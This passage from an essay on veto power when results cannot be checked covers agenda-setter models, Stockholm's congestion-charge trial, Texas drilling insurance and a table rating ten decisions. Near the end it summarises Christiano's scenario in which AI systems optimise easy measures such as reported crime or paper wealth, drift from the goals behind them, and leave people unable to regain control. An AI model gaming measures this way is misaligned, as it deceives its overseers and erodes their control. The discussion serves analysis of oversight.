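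A national legislature can't be compared with a more lenient copy of itself, but other countries sometimes try what it refused. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, held back approval of the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was too weak. Doctors in West Germany, Britain and elsewhere gave it to pregnant women, and thousands of children were born with severely malformed limbs. Without the evidence from those countries, Kelsey's refusal might have looked like an unnecessary delay.

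A veto holder could also approve, at random, a few of the proposals it would normally refuse. To estimate the share of its refusals that are mistakes to within ten percentage points, it would need up to about 96 such approvals (1.96² × 0.25/0.1²), which would take about 19 years at five a year. It would also have to carry out plans that it expects to do harm, which is worse than occasionally rejecting plans it expects to do good, as in Hanson's scheme. This is acceptable for small research grants, but a government that refuses plans because they might start a war cannot approve one in 20 of them to find out whether it has been too cautious.

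## What a veto can secure when results cannot be checked

Even a veto holder who judged every proposal perfectly would have limited power, because the proposer chooses which proposals they see. Romer and Rosenthal worked out the limits of this power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an agenda setter, such as a school superintendent who wants a large budget, knows what the voters want and makes them one take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law takes effect.

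Suppose there is a single veto holder, and policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100. The veto holder's ideal is 50, the proposer's is 90, and the status quo is 20. The veto holder accepts any proposal at least as close to 50 as the status quo is, which means anything from 20 to 80. The proposer therefore offers 80, which passes and leaves the veto holder as far from their ideal as before. If the status quo is 0 instead, the veto holder accepts anything up to 100, so the proposer offers its ideal of 90 and gets it.

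| Status quo | What the veto holder would accept | Result | Distance from their ideal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 50, then 40 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30, then 30 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10, then 10 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 | 0, then 0 |
| 80 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30, then 30 |

A veto therefore protects against proposals that are worse than the status quo, but not against a proposer who withholds better ones. The veto holder would have accepted 50 in every row, but only the proposer could offer it. Better judgment doesn't help, because the veto holder in this example already makes no mistakes.

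The proposer gains most when the status quo is bad. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If the new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition, so a department that also maintains the old bridge has a reason to neglect it.

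Rosenthal himself later wrote, in *The Setter Model* (1990), that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. For example, it leaves out that a proposer may not know the veto holder's ideal and may be able to make another offer. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) points out that the veto holder then has a reason to refuse some plans they prefer to the status quo, in the hope of a better offer.

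A committee can do worse than a single veto holder. Suppose three members each have £4 million for their districts, and the chair, who has nothing, proposes new divisions that need two votes:

| Proposal | Member A | Member B | Member C | Chair | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | A and B |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | A and C |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | B and C |

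After three votes all the members are worse off than when they started. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in its model, the setter gets their favourite outcome from any starting point, even when voters look ahead to later votes. The result needs a condition on preferences that holds in many problems of dividing money. A single veto holder whose preferences stay the same can't be led through such a sequence, because they would refuse any step that left them worse off than the one before.

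### When the veto holder is unsure what is best

Most veto holders don't know exactly which policy is ideal for them, and they learn much of what they know about it from the proposer. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who chooses which facts to reveal. It assumes that the harm from a policy grows with the square of its distance from the ideal, so the veto holder accepts any increase up to twice their best estimate of the ideal increase.

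For example, a ministry wants to add £90 million to a programme's budget. The cabinet thinks the best change is one of four, all equally likely: a cut of £60 million, or a rise of £20 million, £50 million or £70 million. The average is a rise of £20 million, so the cabinet will accept a rise of up to £40 million.

The ministry can do better by commissioning a study that reports only whether the programme is harmful and needs cutting. In one case out of four it is, and the cabinet refuses any increase. In the other three, the best rise averages about £47 million, so the cabinet will accept up to £93 million and the ministry gets the £90 million it wants. If the best rise was in fact £20 million, the cabinet has relied on a true study to approve a plan that is much worse than doing nothing.

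Kim and colleagues find that the ministry does best to reveal nothing when both sides already agree that the budget should rise. It gains from a partial study when the two sides start far apart, which is also when a veto seems most valuable. To protect itself, the cabinet can choose the study's questions and ask both whether the budget should rise and by how much.

An advantage of the status quo is that people have lived with it. Lupia (1992) includes this in a model of referendums where getting on the ballot has a cost and voters hear endorsements they can believe. The cost is useful to a veto holder who cannot read the plan, because a proposer who pays it must expect to gain more than that from approval. This doesn't show that the veto holder will gain too, but the cost also discourages proposers from redrafting until something passes.

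### Refusing everything unclear

Whether a veto holder can safely refuse whatever they can't check depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a plan they can't check has a 70% chance of gaining £100 million and a 30% chance of losing £300 million, for an average loss of £20 million. The veto holder should refuse it if refusing leaves everything as it is, but approve it if refusing lets a disease spread that costs £50 million.

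Refusing is therefore safe when the status quo is tolerable, will stay that way, and allows the proposal to be approved later. A standards body that already has a secure cipher loses little by turning down a new one. A government facing a pandemic or an arming rival may lose more by waiting than by approving a plan it can't understand. Averages are also a poor guide when nobody could recover from the worst outcome. No likely gain would justify a 30% chance of nuclear war. So if both approval and refusal could end in disaster, the veto holder has to compare the chances of disaster under each and cannot assume that refusal is the cautious choice.

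The rule also blocks more good plans as the proposer becomes more capable. When an adviser knows only slightly more than the minister, the minister can follow most of its good plans. But if the adviser knows vastly more, the minister will not be able to follow many of its best plans, and refusing them all gives up most of what the adviser has to offer.

### Simpler plans and criteria set in advance

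The most direct way to get a checkable plan is to demand a simpler one, as Christiano suggested. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, kept it under 10,000 lines of code so that they could prove it correct, which they did in 2009. They kept it that small partly by leaving most of an operating system's work, such as running printers and network cards, to programs the proof doesn't cover.

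A simpler policy can help with diffuse effects, because people can trace a loss to one tax more easily than to twelve interacting ones. But a one-page pension reform still takes 15 years to show its results, and the country still has nothing to compare itself with.

The veto holder can also insist that the proposer state in advance what will count as success. Without this, a proposer can measure many things and report the one that went well. If a drug has no effect on 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

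Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which was registered in advance, 17 showed a benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, which had all declared their main outcome in advance, only two did. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure, so about half could have reported a success if they had not declared a main outcome.

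The registered trials were also all newer, so some of the change may have another cause, such as a shortage of good new drugs. Kaplan and Irvin rule out several alternatives. Trials used placebos about as often in both periods, and companies helped pay for nearly all the later ones, which should have made favorable results more common.

Criteria set in advance mainly help with diffuse effects, where a proposer has many small changes to choose from. They don't bring the result sooner, and the heart trials already had control groups for comparison. The criterion can also be the wrong one. One of the early successes on Kaplan and Irvin's list is a 1992 trial of the diet drug combination fen-phen, with weight loss as its main outcome. Patients lost weight, but in 1997 one of the two drugs came off the American market because it damaged heart valves.

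### The Stockholm trial

A small, reversible trial helps with delay, diffuseness and the missing comparison, provided the effects arrive quickly. Stockholm tried this in 2006 with a charge on cars entering or leaving the inner city. Politicians agreed to run the charge for seven months, switch it off, and then hold a referendum. Eliasson (2014) reports in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the city aimed to cut traffic across the boundary by 10–15%, and that traffic fell by about 22%.

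The best evidence came from turning the charge off, which let the city compare traffic with and without it. Traffic had been almost constant for years before the trial, then fell during it. When the charge ended, traffic rose most of the way back, to 5–10% below its old level. When the charge returned in August 2007, traffic fell again to about its level during the trial. All three changes would be hard to explain without the charge.

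Drivers also noticed the difference, as morning rush-hour delays on the main roads into the city fell by a third. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, in *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, consider it pivotal that the gains were large enough for the public to notice. The share of newspaper articles on the subject that were positive rose from 3% to 42%, and 53% of voters chose to keep the charge. In Edinburgh, by contrast, people voted before trying a charge, and a clear majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. The two cities differ in many ways, so the trial may not fully explain why the votes differed.

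The seven-month trial could not show all the effects of the charge. Eliasson notes that detailed studies of the charge become less meaningful over time, because it gets harder to estimate how much traffic there would have been without it. The result also doesn't fully apply to other places. According to *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, drivers in Stockholm have become more sensitive to the price, while drivers in Gothenburg, which introduced a similar charge in 2013, have become less sensitive.

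Few large decisions allow a trial like this. A seven-month trial of a new pension system would show whether the payments arrive on time, but not whether people save enough over their working lives. A country that tries out a weaker deterrent may not be able to undo what its rival does in the meantime.

### Expiry dates and what happens when a law lapses

If the effects are too slow for a short trial, the veto holder can approve a plan for a fixed period. This helps with delay because the veto holder must decide again after some results have come in. It does little when effects are diffuse or there is nothing to compare them with, because they may be just as unclear at renewal as at the start.

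An expiry date can also make the proposer stronger. When the US Congress was considering laws that would make programmes lapse unless it renewed them, Romer and Rosenthal warned that agencies might welcome this. Few members would let the courts or the army lose all their funding, so an agency could use the threat of a lapse to ask for a larger budget.

In the model, suppose a programme stands at 80 and the veto holder's ideal is still 50. If the programme lapses to 0, the proposer can get 90, which is worse for the veto holder than having no expiry date. If it lapses to 20, the proposer can get 80 again. If it lapses to 40, the most the proposer can get is 60. So the law should say in advance what replaces an expired programme, and the replacement should be something the veto holder can accept.

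School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence that this happens outside the model. Voters had to approve each district's budget, and if they refused, spending fell to a level based on the district's tax records from 1916, which in many places was zero. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* finds that between 1981 and 1986 large districts used these low fallbacks, and the implied threat of closing schools, to get more money than voters wanted to spend. From 1987 to 1990, a refusal left a district with at least the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, find that this change sharply limited the use of the threat.

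### Bonds, insurance and rival proposals

A veto holder who can't tell whether a plan is safe can make the proposer pay for any damage it causes. This works only if the proposer can afford to pay. Suppose a drilling company with £2 million in assets has a 5% chance of a spill that would do £100 million of damage, and a £1 million safety valve would halve that chance. The valve would prevent £2.5 million of damage on average. But the company can lose at most £2 million before it goes bankrupt, so the valve would save it only £50,000 on average, and it doesn't buy one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

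In 2001 Texas passed a law that made oil and gas companies buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set the price by each company's risk and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. In the example, the company would buy the valve because it would make full insurance £2.5 million cheaper. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, finds that small companies' environmental results improved substantially after the law. They also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

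The state didn't have to know which wells were dangerous, because insurers had a reason to find out, but it did have to set the required amount high enough. Texas also collects bonds from drillers to pay for plugging abandoned wells, but the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* quotes the head of a group that monitors the regulator as expecting taxpayers to pay after a wave of bankruptcies.

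Liability helps when damage appears years later, because the proposer still has to care about it. But somebody has to notice the damage and trace it to the proposer, so liability doesn't help when effects are diffuse or there is nothing to compare the outcome with. Insurance has limits too. No insurer could pay for a nuclear war, and insurers need records of many similar cases to set a price, which they have for oil wells but not for constitutions.

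A rival proposal can get the veto holder a plan that the proposer would rather not offer, which none of these measures can do. If someone whose ideal is 10 can also make an offer, the proposer who wants 90 can no longer count on winning with 80, because the rival could beat it with 25. Each has to move closer to 50 to beat the other. Romer and Rosenthal observe that ordinary models of elections assume this kind of competition, which their setter doesn't face.

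In Switzerland, when citizens collect enough signatures for a constitutional change, parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Voters can approve both and say which they prefer. The milder plan doesn't always win. In November 2010, voters approved an initiative to expel foreigners convicted of certain crimes and rejected parliament's more moderate version.

A single proposer that doesn't know what will pass may offer several options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that such a proposer sometimes does best by offering a full menu, from which the veto holder often gets exactly what they want. This theoretical result depends on the proposer's uncertainty, so an AI system that could predict its veto holder's answers well would not have this reason to offer a menu.

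Rival plans help a veto holder compare results only when different places try different plans. Otherwise the veto holder has two forecasts instead of one and still has to decide which to believe. Either way, the results don't arrive sooner or become easier to see.

### What proposers offer when only checkable plans pass

If a veto holder approves only plans they can check, proposers will focus on such plans. This is partly good, because those plans include the clear criteria and reversible trials that the veto holder asked for. But it also favours aims that are easy to measure over aims that matter more. American voters unintentionally had the same effect on politicians when they rewarded spending on disaster relief and ignored spending on preparedness, which was much better value.

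The aim can also change to fit what can be measured. Stockholm exempted "green" cars from its charge and defined them as any car that could run on something other than petrol or diesel. Their share rose from 3% in 2006 to 15% in 2009, partly because of the exemption. But an owner could fill an ethanol car with ordinary petrol and still drive in free, because the city could check the type of car at the boundary but not what was in the tank.

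Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how this might happen with advanced AI. Some goals are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, reducing reported crimes or increasing someone's wealth on paper. Related goals are hard to measure, such as helping someone find out what is true, preventing crime or giving them real control over resources. AI systems can try huge numbers of strategies and keep whatever raises the measure, so they will widen the gap between what is measured and the related goal. For example, a police force could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a law could appear to work by making the problem it was meant to solve harder for people to see.

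People would keep fixing the measures until the system became too complicated for them to understand. Christiano thinks people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily, which would make a strict veto hard to keep.

In the comments on the essay, Christiano says that people will most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that the essay describes what happens if they don't. Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, replied that a halfway state like the one in the essay would not last. If AI systems did roughly what people wanted, people would use them to build better ones and undo the damage. If people had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Shulman's objection is strong where people can tell that something has gone wrong,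 but weaker for goals that nobody can measure, because the better AI systems would need a way to identify what to undo.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* turns the choice into two conditions. It is safe to hand a task to AI when the machine is cheaper than a person and when people can also afford to verify the result. The paper gives the cost of verifying a task as

w × t / S,

where w is what an expert's time costs, t is how long the true result takes to appear, and S is the expert's experience. A program that shows its faults within an hour and a pension reform that takes 15 years differ in t by a factor of about 131,000.

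The formula overstates the burden of waiting, because an expert can do other work for most of those 15 years. The paper counts all of them because somebody is responsible for the mistake until it comes to light. The formula also can't handle decisions whose true result never appears, however long people wait, because there is nothing to compare them with.

The paper predicts that companies will automate tasks that are cheap to automate even when the results are too expensive to verify, because the companies keep the gains while other people share the risk. It also predicts that checking will become harder, because people become good judges partly by doing routine work, and AI is taking over that work from junior staff. A veto holder who relies on experienced officials today may have none to rely on in 20 years.

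The paper recommends investing in tools that let people see what AI systems do and in simulations where people can practise. A veto holder could also reserve part of the budget for plans that look valuable but can't be checked, and approve only those whose worst result the country could withstand. Some of that money would be wasted, but proposers would have less reason to give up on everything hard to measure.

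### Ten decisions compared

The table rates ten decisions on how difficult their results are to judge. High ratings for delay, diffuseness and dependence on the counterfactual make a decision harder to judge. A high rating for repeatability makes it easier to learn from mistakes, and a high rating for reversibility makes it easier to undo them.

| Decision | Delay | Diffuseness | Counterfactual dependence | Repeatability | Reversibility |
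|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a machine-checked proof | low | low | low | high | high |
| Merging a change to a program | low | low | low | high | high |
| Adopting a cipher as a standard | high | low | low | high | medium |
| Approving a cancer drug | medium | low | high | high | medium |
| Introducing a congestion charge | low | medium | medium | medium | high |
| Building a railway | high | medium | medium | medium | low |
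| Building flood defences | high | low | high | medium | low |
| Reforming pensions | high | high | high | low | low |
| Adopting a constitution | high | high | high | low | low |
| Choosing a nuclear deterrence posture | high | low | high | low | medium |

Several of these ratings are debatable. For example, a change to a program gets a low rating for delay because most faults show up in tests or early use, but some surface much later.

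A cipher may go unbroken for years, so the delay is long. But a working attack proves the weakness without any comparison, and anyone with the skill can repeat it.

The cancer drug and the pension reform both have a high rating for counterfactual dependence. The rating matters less for the drug because a trial can compare thousands of patients with the same disease, while no similar comparison is available for the reform.

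Drivers could feel the shorter journeys that Stockholm's congestion charge brought, but not the cleaner air. Eliasson cites an estimate that the charge prevents 25 to 30 early deaths a year in the Stockholm area, too few for any resident to notice among two million people. Judging the charge's effect depends only moderately on estimating what would have happened without it, because traffic had been so steady before the trial.

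Passengers are easy to count once a railway opens, but estimating how they would have travelled without it is harder. Flood defences get a medium rating for repeatability because researchers can compare thousands of places, although each town builds its own wall and must wait for a flood to test it.

Parliament can repeal a pension reform in an afternoon but can't give people back the 15 years in which they saved too little, so the reform is rated low for reversibility. Constitutions are rated low for the same reason. Countries can amend them, but the original text's effects on courts, parties and borders may remain.

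The deterrence posture gets a low rating for diffuseness because everyone would notice a nuclear war. Its reversibility is the hardest rating to settle, because a government can change its doctrine within months if the peace holds but cannot undo a war that the old doctrine failed to prevent.
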